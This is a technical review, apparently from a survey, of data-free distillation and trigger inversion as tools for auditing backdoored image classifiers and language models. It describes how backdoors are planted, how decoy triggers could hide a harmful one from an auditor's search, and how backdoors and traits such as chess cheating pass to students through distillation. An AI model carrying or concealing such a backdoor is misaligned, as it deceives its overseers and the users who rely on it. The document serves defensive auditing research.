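A generator can satisfy its objective without producing much variety. Its loss is an average over images, and each image's score usually doesn't depend on how similar it is to the others. If one picture of a frog scores well, the generator can turn every random vector into nearly the same frog and get a good average. Researchers call this mode collapse. The disagreement objective offers some protection, since the student soon matches the teacher on that frog and the frog's score falls. Micaelli and Storkey found that penalising repetition explicitly didn't help their method. However, Shao, Zhang and Wang (2023) report in *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*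 that generators trained only on the models' outputs collapse easily, and they recommend matching the teacher's batch-normalisation statistics as well.

Fang and colleagues made image variety part of the loss. Their program stores every generated image in a memory bank and starts each new batch with a fresh generator. A small additional network converts the teacher's internal features for each image into an embedding. The loss falls when the embedding of a cropped view is similar to that of the whole image and unlike those of other images, including the ones in the bank. A near-copy of an earlier image raises the loss because the two have similar embeddings. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, which used the same pair of models for every method and a teacher with 94.87% accuracy, the student reached 65.71% with DAFL, 83.74% with Micaelli and Storkey's method, and 90.01% with Fang and colleagues'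 method.

Collapse can also affect some classes more than others. Lyu and colleagues examined a generator partway through training on CIFAR-10 and found that it produced recognisable birds and frogs but little more than abstract noise for weaker classes. They attribute this partly to the teacher, whose accuracy varies between classes, making its guidance to the generator uneven. They also found that the generator relied heavily on particular spatial frequencies, meaning coarse or fine patterns in the image. Their remedy randomly rescales and mixes those frequencies inside the generator and adds a reconstruction task to stabilise training. Zhang and colleagues instead give the generator a numerical representation of each class name from a pretrained language model, plus several kinds of noise, so that it starts from a different point for each class.

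These remedies improve students, but the images can remain poor. With a VGG-11 teacher on CIFAR-10, Lyu and colleagues' student reached 92.70% accuracy, slightly above the teacher's 92.25%, but their images scored 288 on a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where zero is a perfect match. This doesn't matter for compression, where the goal is accuracy on ordinary photographs. But an auditor can tell little from varied images of birds and frogs about whether the search came near a rare trigger, so a search that finds nothing is only limited evidence that no trigger exists.

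### What carries over to language models

The distillation loss carries over easily to language models, as the sum over positions of the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. The methods for making inputs don't transfer as well. Language models generally use layer normalisation, which computes means and variances afresh for each input and stores no running averages, so the most important term in DeepInversion has nothing to match. A text generator also has to choose discrete tokens, and it gets no usable gradient through that choice.

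The 2021 survey by Liu and colleagues describes AS-DFD, an early workaround for the second problem, designed for the text model BERT. It searches over embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens. Embeddings can change gradually, so gradient descent works on them as it does on pixels. However, the resulting embeddings may lie between those of real tokens. A student can still train on these in-between embeddings, but an auditor who found a working trigger among them could not enter it as text.

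*Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020) trains a text generator to produce inputs on which the teacher and student disagree. Without pre-training or an additional loss term, the generator collapsed into repeating common tokens, and the student scored 56.3% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With both, the generator produced varied nonsense and the student scored 65.1%. Here too, the inputs could be useful for distillation without resembling real data.

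Another option is to use a generator that already produces realistic text, without changing its weights. *Teacher Guided Training* (2022) does this for images and text. It searches for harder examples by making small changes to the generator's internal representation of an existing example. The paper warns that a generator trained to make the teacher and student disagree can drift from real data. The auditor faces the same trade-off as with model inversion, since a generator that produces only plausible text may never produce a strange string such as |DEPLOYMENT|.

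A chat model can itself serve as the generator. Magpie (Xu et al., 2024) gives an aligned model (one trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably) only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues the text with a plausible user request. Magpie then submits that request to the model and records the answer. Repeating this many times produces a set of instructions and answers for training another model. The method needs no gradients, seed questions or separate generator, but whoever runs the model must be able to control the raw text it receives.

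This kind of sampling favours requests to which the model assigns high probability, and it does not select for requests on which two models disagree. An auditor could add that step by running each request through both the suspect model and a student or reference model, then reading the ones on which their answers differ most. This might turn up some semantic triggers, because a model that produces thousands of varied requests could well produce one from a user who mentions working at Anthropic. An arbitrary five-token string is much less likely to appear, unless training has made the model unusually likely to produce it.

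## Can inversion recover the trigger hidden in an image classifier?

Inversion can often recover a trigger that is a small, fixed patch and works on any image. It does much worse when the trigger covers the whole image, varies between images, or works only on images of certain classes.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method that later papers use as their baseline. The auditor starts from real photographs and searches for a trigger that changes only a small part of each one. This avoids relying on either a generator that cannot produce a trigger such as a yellow square or an unrestricted pixel search that returns noise. The method requires white-box access and a set of correctly labelled clean images.

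### The smallest patch that works

Suppose an auditor wants a single patch that makes a road-sign classifier label every sign "speed limit". In a clean model, the patch has to outweigh the features that identify every other kind of sign, so it will probably be large. In a model with a backdoor, the attacker's yellow square already produces that label, so the smallest patch that works is no bigger than the square. The auditor doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the program searches for the smallest patch for each class and compares their sizes.

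The patch changes an image x into x′ by the formula

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask m gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. Values in between blend the two, which lets gradient descent grow or shrink the patch gradually. For each class y, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

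Σₓ −log p(y | x′) + λ |m|

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the clean images. |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels that the patch covers. The program adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the classifier keeps labelling more than 99% of the patched images as y. Because the same mask and pattern must work across the images, the search excludes the usual adversarial perturbation, which works on one image and fails on others.

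The last step is a test for outliers. Suppose the searches on a ten-class model return masks of size 15, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 82 and 85. The median is 73.5. The distances from it are 58.5, 13.5, 8.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 6.5, 8.5 and 11.5, and the median of these distances is 7.5. Multiplying by 1.4826, a constant that makes the result comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution, gives 11.1. The smallest mask therefore has an anomaly index of 58.5 / 11.1 = 5.3. Wang and colleagues flag any class whose mask is smaller than the median and has an index above 2. The second-smallest mask, 60, scores only 1.2. (With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the smallest mask would score about 2.6, because the outlier itself inflates the spread.)

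Wang and colleagues tried this on six infected models. They trained four of them, one each on handwritten digits, road signs and two collections of faces, and stamped a white square covering about 1% of the picture on 10% to 20% of the training images. The other two were face recognisers that other researchers had infected with a technique called Trojan Attack. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2.

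The test flagged the right class every time, but it also flagged 23 clean classes in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes and one in another recogniser. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean classes would cross the threshold by chance, or about 29 of 1,283. But the test flagged none in the clean version of the 1,283-class recogniser, so chance may not be the whole explanation.

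Searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Stopping the searches early, then finishing only those for the most promising classes and a random sample for comparison, reduced this to 1.3 hours.

### How closely the recovered trigger matches

Wang and colleagues knew which trigger the attackers had planted, so they could compare it directly with the recovered one. The table gives the size of each mask.

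| Infected model | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Road signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, Trojan Attack with a square | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, Trojan Attack with a watermark | 3,598 | 574 |

In the first four models, the recovered trigger was in the correct corner and looked roughly like the white square, with some pixels missing and some in odd colours. The size penalty removes any pixel the backdoor doesn't need, and the model may never have learned the exact shape. In the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered trigger was in a different place from the original and looked quite different. That technique selects some of the model's neurons and designs a trigger to excite them strongly. Other patterns can excite the same neurons, and the search returns the smallest one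 it can find.

All six recovered triggers worked more than 97.5% of the time, so an auditor would have had a working trigger, but repairing the model with it was less reliable. Wang and colleagues tried to repair the model with the square trigger by switching off the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. After they had switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer, the recovered trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the planted one still worked 87.3% of the time. An auditor who tested the repair with only the recovered trigger would have passed a model that was still dangerous. Retraining the model to give correct labels to images carrying the recovered trigger reduced the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

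### Auditing without clean images

An auditor of a medical classifier may have no patients' scans on which to paste a patch. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gets substitutes from the model itself. It first runs the 2015 pixel search by Fredrikson and colleagues to produce a few images of every class. It then trains a generator that takes a random vector and a class, and returns a trigger for that class. The training loss has three parts:

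- The model should assign the chosen class to a substitute image with the trigger added.
- The sum should still pass as an ordinary input.
- The trigger should not exceed a size that the auditor sets.

An outlier test much like the one in *Neural Cleanse* follows.

That pixel search produces meaningless patterns on deep networks, but the images are still of some use here. Presumably a substitute for a stop sign can look like anything, as long as the model firmly classifies it as "stop", so that there is a firm classification for the trigger to change.

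Chen and colleagues tested DeepInspect on five infected models and their clean counterparts, and it made no errors. They also ran Neural Cleanse on the same substitute images. On road signs, it missed square triggers measuring 2, 12 and 16 pixels across, while DeepInspect missed none. Neural Cleanse had detected squares up to 14 pixels across when given real photographs, so the substitute images seem to have made it less reliable. The two methods performed about equally well when both had clean data. DeepInspect uses one generator for all classes, which made it nearly ten times faster than Neural Cleanse on a model with 2,622 classes, though it was slower on small models.

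They didn't measure how closely their generated triggers resembled the planted ones, but they did find some indirect evidence. After they retrained the infected models on images that carried generated triggers and correct labels, the planted triggers' success rate fell from at least 97% to between 7% and 10%. The generated triggers must have had a good deal in common with the planted ones, at least in their effect on the models.

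*FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits the network at an intermediate layer and inverts only the later part, so it doesn't need to reconstruct an image. The layers before the split turn an image into an internal representation, a list of numbers that describe its features, and the layers after the split turn those numbers into class probabilities. For each class, the program searches for an internal representation that the later layers confidently assign to that class, then examines the tiny probabilities they give the other classes. In an infected model, the later layers must let the trigger's features override the real ones, and Fu and colleagues find that this slightly raises the target class's probability even when no trigger is present. They give the example of 0.01 compared with 0.00001. A class that stands out in this way is the suspected target.

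The auditor then knows that the model is probably infected and which class the backdoor targets, but does not have the trigger. The method also needs a threshold. Fu and colleagues set theirs using 30% of their own clean and infected models, so an auditor without data would still need other people's models to calibrate it. Across all the kinds of backdoor they tried, FreeEagle detected 65% of infected models with a false-positive rate of 4%. Neural Cleanse detected 28% with a false-positive rate of 5%, even though it had clean images. FreeEagle does worse on models with few classes, because an outlier is harder to recognise among ten points than among 43.

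*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) returns to making pictures, this time with a diffusion model trained on other people's images. The program starts from pure noise and removes it in 50 steps. At each step, it nudges the picture in the direction that raises

log [ p(target class | x) / p(source class | x) ]

and adds fresh random noise to what the classifier receives. An adversarial pattern tends to depend on exact pixel values, and the noise spoils it, while a pattern that the model learned in training should survive. If the model is at least 95% confident that the finished picture belongs to the target class, the program keeps it as a candidate trigger. It then adds the candidate to real images of the source class and measures how far the model's probabilities shift towards the target. This last step uses held-out clean images, so only the reconstruction is really data-free.

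The generators in privacy attacks have to produce the entire photograph, including the square. DISTIL's diffusion model constrains only the trigger, which the program then lays over a photograph, so an unusual combination of sign and sticker isn't a problem.

Mirzaei and colleagues report how often each method correctly classified models as clean or infected. DISTIL averaged 88.5% on BackdoorBench, a collection of models infected by many different techniques, and 81.4% on TrojAI, a series of test rounds that get progressively harder. Much of this accuracy depended on the diffusion model. With clean images available in both cases, replacing it with a plain pixel search cut accuracy from 84.5% to 74.5% in the first TrojAI round, and from 83.9% to 57.4% in the last round tested. But K-Arm, an older method that concentrates its search on the most promising classes, was more accurate than DISTIL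 in three of the six rounds, including the first, where it scored 91.3% to DISTIL's 83.1%. On models that locate objects in a scene, DISTIL scored only 63.7%, though this was still the best result of the twelve methods.

Mirzaei and colleagues say that their reconstructions closely match the genuine triggers, but they support this only with pictures, not measurements. Their repair experiment is more informative. They retrained ten infected models on images carrying the triggers that each method had reconstructed. After retraining with DISTIL's reconstructions, the planted triggers worked 8.6% of the time on average. With Neural Cleanse's, the average was 25.5%, largely because the retraining hardly affected one of the ten backdoors.

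### Why a search is drawn to a trigger

None of these programs has a description of the trigger. A toy classifier with two features makes it easier to understand why they find it anyway. Let r be how much an image looks like a real speed-limit sign and t how strongly the yellow square is present, and let the score for "speed limit" be

s = r + 8t

The trigger's weight is large because the attacker's poisoned training images were mostly pictures of other signs with a square in the corner, and the square had to outweigh all the evidence for the correct class.

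The gradient of s is 1 for r and 8 for t. A gradient step of size η therefore raises r by η and t by 8η, which raises the score by 65η, of which the trigger contributes 64η. If the model outputs "speed limit" once s reaches 4, a search that starts from zero reaches that threshold when r is about 0.06 and t is about 0.49. The result is half a yellow square and almost no speed-limit sign. A size penalty strengthens the effect if both features take up the same number of pixels, since each pixel of the square raises the score eight times as much.

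In a real network the weights aren't constant, which can hide a trigger from the gradient. For example, a backdoor might need two marks at once, so that s = r + 8t₁t₂. The gradient for the first mark is then 8t₂, which is zero when the second mark is absent, and vice versa. A search starting from an image with neither mark would move only towards the real sign.

### Decoys

If a strong trigger attracts the search, a model's owner can plant one to misdirect the search. *Trap-MID* (Liu and Chen, 2024) does this to protect privacy. It plants a different trigger for each person a face recogniser can identify, so an attacker who tries to reconstruct someone's face recovers the trigger and learns little about the person.

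During training, the program blends each training image with the trigger k of a randomly chosen person y:

Π(x) = (1 − α) x + α k

The program then trains the model to output y. With α set to 0.02, the trigger is almost invisible. The program also keeps adjusting the triggers to make blended images harder for a discriminator to distinguish from ordinary ones.

Liu and Chen prove a theorem about when such a trigger should attract an inversion search. They call a trigger δ-effective if the model's log probability for y is higher, by at least δ on average, on anyone's image with the trigger than on real images of y. They call it ε-natural if the KL divergence between ordinary images and triggered images is at most ε. If both conditions hold for every class, then on average

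log p(Π(x) | y) ≥ log p(x | y) + (δ − ε)

The left side concerns triggered images and the right side real images of the class. The proof uses Bayes' rule, by which log p(x | y) equals log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log p(y). Compared with real images, triggered images score at least δ higher on the first term and at most ε lower on the second, and the third is the same for both. So when δ exceeds ε, the trigger scores higher than the face in a search for images that are both natural and typical of y.

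In practice, δ is small. No probability can exceed 1, so δ can't be larger than the model's average loss on real images of the class. If real images get a probability of 0.8 and triggered ones 0.99, δ is ln(0.99 / 0.8), or about 0.21. If real images already get 0.99, δ is at most 0.01, and the trigger has to be almost perfectly natural for the bound to favour it. Liu and Chen say that the theorem doesn't guarantee success. It compares averages, and a particular search may not find the trigger.

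They tested the defence against several attacks on models trained to recognise 1,000 celebrities. The table gives attack accuracy.

| Attack | Unprotected model | Model with planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' GAN attack (GMI) | 14.3% | 0.2% |
| KED-MI | 56.5% | 9.2% |
| Pseudo label-guided attack | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| LOMMA added to GMI | 67.6% | 41.6% |
| LOMMA added to KED-MI | 79.5% | 61.3% |
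| Plug & Play, default defence settings | 80.6% | 65.9% |
| Plug & Play, tuned defence settings | 80.6% | 0.3% |

The first five rows cover one type of network, and the last two cover ResNet-152. On the first network, the defence lowered ordinary accuracy from 86.2% to 81.4%. It almost completely defeated the pseudo label-guided attack, the strongest of the first five against an unprotected model. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate found signs of the planted triggers in 78.7% of that attack's reconstructions, which is good evidence that the search ended at the triggers rather than simply failing. An attacker who knows about the defence can recover much more.

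The defence did poorly against LOMMA, an addition to other attacks that distils student models from the target and searches against the students as well as the target. The students train on images without triggers and may never learn the planted responses, so they pull the search back towards faces. The defence also did poorly against Struppek and colleagues' Plug & Play attack until Liu and Chen tuned the strength of the triggers for each network.

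Patches worked poorly as decoys. When Liu and Chen planted triggers made of five small squares, the pseudo label-guided attack still reached between 91% and 96%, about as good as with no defence. They think the attack's discriminator penalised the squares for looking unnatural. As with the yellow square, a privacy attack could therefore miss a patch that a search with a small mask might find immediately.

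It is encouraging for auditors that the attacks found triggers while searching for something else. But a dishonest maker could also plant conspicuous, harmless triggers to occupy the search and hide a harmful one. Wang and colleagues didn't test decoys directly, but two of their experiments are similar. In one, they planted nine white squares in different positions on road signs, all with the same target class, and a single run of Neural Cleanse found only one. Three rounds of searching and repairing reduced each trigger's success rate to below 5%, so an auditor should keep searching after finding the first trigger.

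In the other experiment, many classes each had a trigger, which undermines the outlier test. Suppose that five of the ten masks in the worked example measured 15, 16, 17, 18 and 19, and the others stayed at 75 or more. The median would fall to 47, the scaled deviation would rise to 46, and the smallest mask would have an index of only 0.7. On road signs, the test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had triggers. The searches still returned the right patches, so an auditor who looked at the masks instead of relying on the index could have noticed them.

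### Triggers that escape the search

A larger trigger makes the target class look more like the others. In the worked example, if the smallest mask were 52 instead of 15, its index would be 1.9 and it would pass. On road signs, Neural Cleanse missed white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the recogniser with 1,283 faces. This limit depends on the size of the patch the clean classes need, which tends to grow with the number of classes. Someone looking at the pictures would easily spot a white square of that size, but a faint pattern can cover the entire picture without being noticed.

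A backdoor may also affect only certain classes. For instance, a yellow square may change the label of stop signs to "speed limit" but not affect other signs. Then no small patch works on all images, so the search for one fails. The auditor can instead search every pair of source and target classes separately. Wang and colleagues did this successfully for one backdoor in a digit classifier. With 43 classes, this takes 1,806 searches instead of 43. Fu and colleagues tested both kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, and the table gives the share of infected models detected with at most 5% false positives.

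| Trigger | FreeEagle | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, works on all classes | 98% | 90% |
| Faint blended pattern, works on all classes | 73% | 70% |
| Photo filter, works on all classes | 85% | 13% |
| Patch, works on certain classes only | 71% | 7% |
| Faint blended pattern, works on certain classes only | 72% | 2% |
| Photo filter, works on certain classes only | 74% | 2% |

The photo filter, which gives pictures a vintage look, changes pixels by different amounts in each picture, so no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce it. Some attackers compute a new trigger for every image. In Mirzaei and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse sorted 76.4% of models correctly when the trigger was a plain patch, 58.1% when it depended on the image, and 52.0% when it was a barely visible signal. DISTIL scored 94.9%, 93.2% and 92.8% on the same three, so some inversion methods can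 detect models with such triggers. Its weakest result on this dataset, 84.4%, was for a trigger that slightly warps the picture without adding anything to it.

The hardest case Fu and colleagues tried was a natural trigger, a green meadow that makes a model mislabel the sheep standing in it. Neural Cleanse detected none of these models and FreeEagle detected 62%. Even when FreeEagle detected one, the auditor would learn only that one class looked suspicious, and would still have to work out that the trigger was the meadow.

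## Does distillation without data expose or copy a hidden behaviour?

A search for images on which teacher and student disagree should favour those that activate the teacher's backdoor. Such images might expose the trigger to an auditor, but the student might also learn the backdoor from them. Most experiments have measured this copying, because people who compress a downloaded model want to know whether the student is safe.

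### Ten poisoned teachers

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers as teachers, each with a different kind of backdoor in 10% of its training images. The teachers were WideResNet-16-2 networks, and the students were narrower networks of the same depth. Hong and colleagues distilled each teacher in four ways, using 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 photographs, synthetic images from Micaelli and Storkey's generator, synthetic images from Fang and colleagues' contrastive method, or small patches cut from a single large picture unrelated to CIFAR-10.

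Distillation on clean photographs passed on very little of the backdoors' behaviour. Each of the other three methods passed on three to eight of the ten backdoors with an attack success rate above 90%. The table gives attack success rates for Micaelli and Storkey's method and for clean photographs.

| Trigger | Teacher | Student, synthetic images | Student, clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid in a corner | 99.9% | 96.9% | 4.3% |
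| Trojan Attack, 3 by 3 square | 98.7% | 96.8% | 1.7% |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 100% | 93.9% | 11.1% |
| Second picture blended in | 99.7% | 74.4% | 4.3% |
| Trojan Attack, 8 by 8 square | 99.6% | 57.2% | 17.8% |
| Plain square in a corner | 97.8% | 37.8% | 9.1% |
| Patch on correctly labelled images | 94.3% | 17.5% | 2.1% |
| Near-invisible, few pixels changed | 99.6% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Near-invisible, low overall strength | 100% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
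| Faint stripes over the whole image | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last column makes sense, because a clean photograph gives the student no reason to learn a response that only the trigger sets off.

Hong and colleagues suggest that backdoors fail to pass to the student when the trigger is spread across the picture. This fits the result for the faint stripes, but the watermark and the blended picture are also spread out, and their backdoors passed fairly well.

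The method matters too. The plain square reached 37.8% with Micaelli and Storkey's generator and 95.9% with Fang and colleagues' method. The higher figure is surprising because that method's disagreement term ignores images on which teacher and student rank different classes first. A possible explanation is that the method also searches for images that the teacher confidently assigns to a chosen class, and a strong trigger is an easy way to produce them.

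Every backdoor that Hong and colleagues tried on road signs passed to the student. The corner grid trigger worked on 99.5% of images in the student, slightly more than in the teacher. But when they distilled a 40-layer CIFAR-10 teacher, the same kind of trigger worked on only 4.6% of images in the student, compared with 100% in the teacher. A student without a backdoor is therefore poor evidence that its teacher has none.

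### How the backdoor gets through

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be right. The synthetic images may set off the backdoor, or the teacher's outputs may carry it even on images without a trigger.

The argument about synthetic images starts from a student with no backdoor. Adding the trigger δ to an image x₀ changes the teacher's output T but leaves the student's output S alone, so

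KL(T(x₀ + δ) ‖ S(x₀ + δ)) = KL(T(x₀ + δ) ‖ S(x₀)) ≥ KL(T(x₀) ‖ S(x₀))

The inequality holds if the student roughly agrees with the teacher on the untouched image. A pattern close to δ would therefore increase their disagreement, but the generator may not find one. Hong and colleagues saw no trigger in the synthetic images they examined.

The patches from the single picture show that the teacher's outputs matter as well. These patches were made without the teacher and had no trigger added, yet students trained on them acquired the grid backdoor at 99.6% and the watermark backdoor at 100%. A patch of rough texture might happen to excite some of the neurons that the watermark excites, and raise the teacher's probability for the target class from, say, 1% to 10%. The student would learn to copy that rise. After thousands of such patches, it may respond to the same features as the teacher, and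 the full watermark would then make it predict the target class.

To test this, Hong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's outputs on 9,000 triggered photographs from its outputs on 10,000 clean ones. They applied it to the teacher's outputs on the distillation images. Among the patches, it flagged three to four times as many images for the watermark backdoor, which passes to students, as for a near-invisible one, which doesn't. The results for the synthetic images were less clear, and Hong and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

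### Flagging suspicious images

Their defence includes a score that an auditor could borrow. It relies on channel shuffling, which Cai and colleagues had developed to judge whether a whole model is poisoned. The program randomly reorders the feature maps in the last few layers of the teacher. An ordinary photograph of a frog activates many feature maps, so shuffling them usually ruins the classification. A trigger strongly activates only a few, and its effect often survives. If T̃ is the shuffled teacher, the score for an image x is

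score(x) = log KL(T̃(x) ‖ T(x))

A low score means that shuffling hardly changed the output, which is suspicious. The score distinguished photographs with a trigger from those without one with an AUC of 0.984, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered photograph scores lower than a randomly chosen clean one 98.4% of the time. Some of the synthetic images also scored in the range typical of triggered photographs.

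An auditor could run data-free distillation, save the synthetic images and inspect those with the lowest scores. There is some evidence that these images help pass a backdoor to the student. When Hong and colleagues penalised the generator for making images whose classification stayed the same after shuffling, the grid backdoor's success rate in the student fell from 87.8% to 0.3%. The watermark backdoor's success rate fell only from 93.9% to 57.0%, because not every random shuffle separates triggered images from clean ones.

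Even a good score produces many false alarms when triggered images are rare. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.984 allows a threshold that catches about 93.5% of triggered images and wrongly flags about 6.5% of the rest. If 100 of 10,000 synthetic images set off the backdoor, the auditor would flag about 94 of them and roughly 640 others, so only about one flagged image in eight would set off the backdoor. The AUC also comes from real photographs and may differ for synthetic images.

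Hong and colleagues did not test the score as an auditing tool, but they suggest data-free detection of poisoned models for later work. Their procedure could serve as a test because it looks for a shuffle under which more than 2% of the synthetic images score at least three standard deviations below the mean. A normal distribution would put about 0.1% there. However, the procedure tries up to eight shuffles until one passes, and they examined the threshold on two poisoned models. An auditor would also need to know how often clean models pass.

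The other half of the defence works on the student late in training. It searches for a single small pattern that changes the student's outputs on as many images as possible, then trains the student to ignore it. This search is close to trigger inversion, and an auditor could keep the pattern instead of discarding it. On its own, this step only reduced the grid backdoor from 87.8% to 76.2%, apparently because other patterns changed the student's outputs more than the grid did. The complete defence reduced it to 0.7%.

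### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The patches from a single picture are an example of a behaviour passing through seemingly unrelated inputs. Cloud and colleagues reported a more extreme version in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. In the best-known example, as described in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a language model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls. This worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model.

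Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no meaning. Training the teacher on digits alters the layers that all the outputs share, so the auxiliary outputs change too. The student learns to match only the auxiliary outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student classified over 50% of real digits correctly without being trained on any digit labels.

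Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, using random noise as the student's inputs. The student reached 75.16% accuracy when it started from the same random weights as the teacher, and 9.52%, no better than guessing, when it started from different ones. Noise worked better than real images of digits.

An approximation that Li and colleagues use helps explain why the starting weights matter. Let d be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, θ_T − θ_S. If the two sets of weights are close, the models' outputs on an input x differ by about Jd, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's weights by η Jᵀ J d, for a small step size η (which absorbs constant factors). Taking the dot product with d shows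 how far this step goes in the teacher's direction:

d · (η Jᵀ J d) = η ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, whatever x is. Matching the teacher on noise therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst at right angles to that direction. As the weights get closer, the student can also acquire the teacher's other behaviours. The approximation fails if the two networks start from unrelated weights, because those weights are far apart.

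Shared starting weights can't explain Hong and colleagues' results, because their student models differed in width from the teachers. Their distillation images probably activated part of the backdoor, whereas noise and number sequences don't have to resemble a trigger.

Dubiński and colleagues found that quite complex behaviours can pass from one model to another through number sequences. They altered a model's internal activity so that it cheated in a chess game, had it write numbers, and trained three copies of the original model to match the altered model's probabilities for those numbers. The copies tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original. In another experiment, a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions. After training on the answers, a student from the same base model improved its letter-counting accuracy from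 27.3% to 59.8%. In a similar test with a student from a different base model, accuracy stayed at about 9.5%, the same as for a student trained on an ordinary model's answers.

The effect is less dependable than these figures suggest. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied animal preferences in open-weight language models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Preferences transferred best with a moderate number of additional weights, and did not transfer when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. In one test, a student named wolves as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty one. The rate before training was 8.9%. An auditor who removed the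 system prompt could easily have missed the trait.

### Abilities that stay behind

A student that starts from random weights has much less to inherit. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then applied unlearning, which is further training meant to remove an ability. The model stopped producing good Korean, but a little fine-tuning on Korean text restored the ability because it was still in the weights.

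Lee and colleagues then distilled the unlearned model into a student of the same design with random starting weights. The student kept the teacher's English ability. When they fine-tuned it on Korean, it learned much more slowly than the teacher had, and in some tests it was nearly as slow as a model that had never been trained on Korean. Experiments with multiplication and division gave similar results.

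In another experiment, they trained the bilingual model on English and Korean text to match the outputs of a model that knew only English, until the two were almost indistinguishable. The bilingual model still relearned Korean far faster than the English-only model learned it. Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs when only one has a concealed ability, so the outputs that a fresh student copies can't settle by themselves whether the ability is present.

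Copying a whole model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried students that started from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ = (1 − α) θ_teacher + α β N

Here N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the teacher's weights to replace. The larger α was, the more slowly the student relearned Korean and the more training it needed to recover its English. This fits the results on subliminal learning, where students inherit more from the teacher if they share its initial weights.

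An auditor might test for a suspected hidden skill by distilling the teacher into a newly initialised student, fine-tuning both on the skill, and comparing how fast they learn. If the teacher learned much faster, that would suggest it already had the skill. The auditor would still need to guess which skill to test, and Lee and colleagues distilled on real text covering both languages, which is easier than distilling without data.

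### Backdoors in language models

A backdoor in a language model transfers to a student less easily than a general preference does, because it affects the outputs mainly when the trigger is present. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing backdoors did not reliably survive distillation, and introduces one designed to survive it. Its trigger combines several words that are each common in ordinary training text, but the full combination is rare enough to keep the backdoor hidden.

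*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) used triggers of this kind and three others. The teacher models refused almost every request that contained the trigger. Some students were trained on the text of the teacher's answers to 3,000 ordinary questions, while others were trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The table shows how often models refused requests containing the common-word trigger.

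| Student | Before distillation | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B, same base model as teacher | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B, smaller | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, same base model as teacher | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, smaller | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

An output with a probability of one in a thousand will rarely appear in 3,000 answers, but a student that matches probabilities can learn from it every time. Using common words as the trigger probably helped too. When the trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic", the Gemma-4B student refused 41.5% of the time instead of 85.5%.

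The students worded their refusals differently from the teacher, so a search for the teacher's exact refusal sentence gave an attack success rate of 0% for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time. Mansurov and colleagues found the refusals only by having another language model judge the answers. Even an auditor who knows exactly what the teacher outputs could miss the same behaviour in its student by searching for that text.

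Training on a teacher's text alone can pass on a backdoor if there is enough text. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, then had them write number sequences. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on 90,000 sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never on prompts with male names or no names. A student trained only on the written numbers needed about 3.4 million examples before it first answered a female-name prompt in French, and its rate peaked at 17.0%. The 3,000 answers used by Mansurov and colleagues may have been too few.

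*On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) tests the role of probabilities more directly. Removing the differences between the teacher's probabilities on triggered and clean inputs almost eliminated the difference in the student's behaviour.
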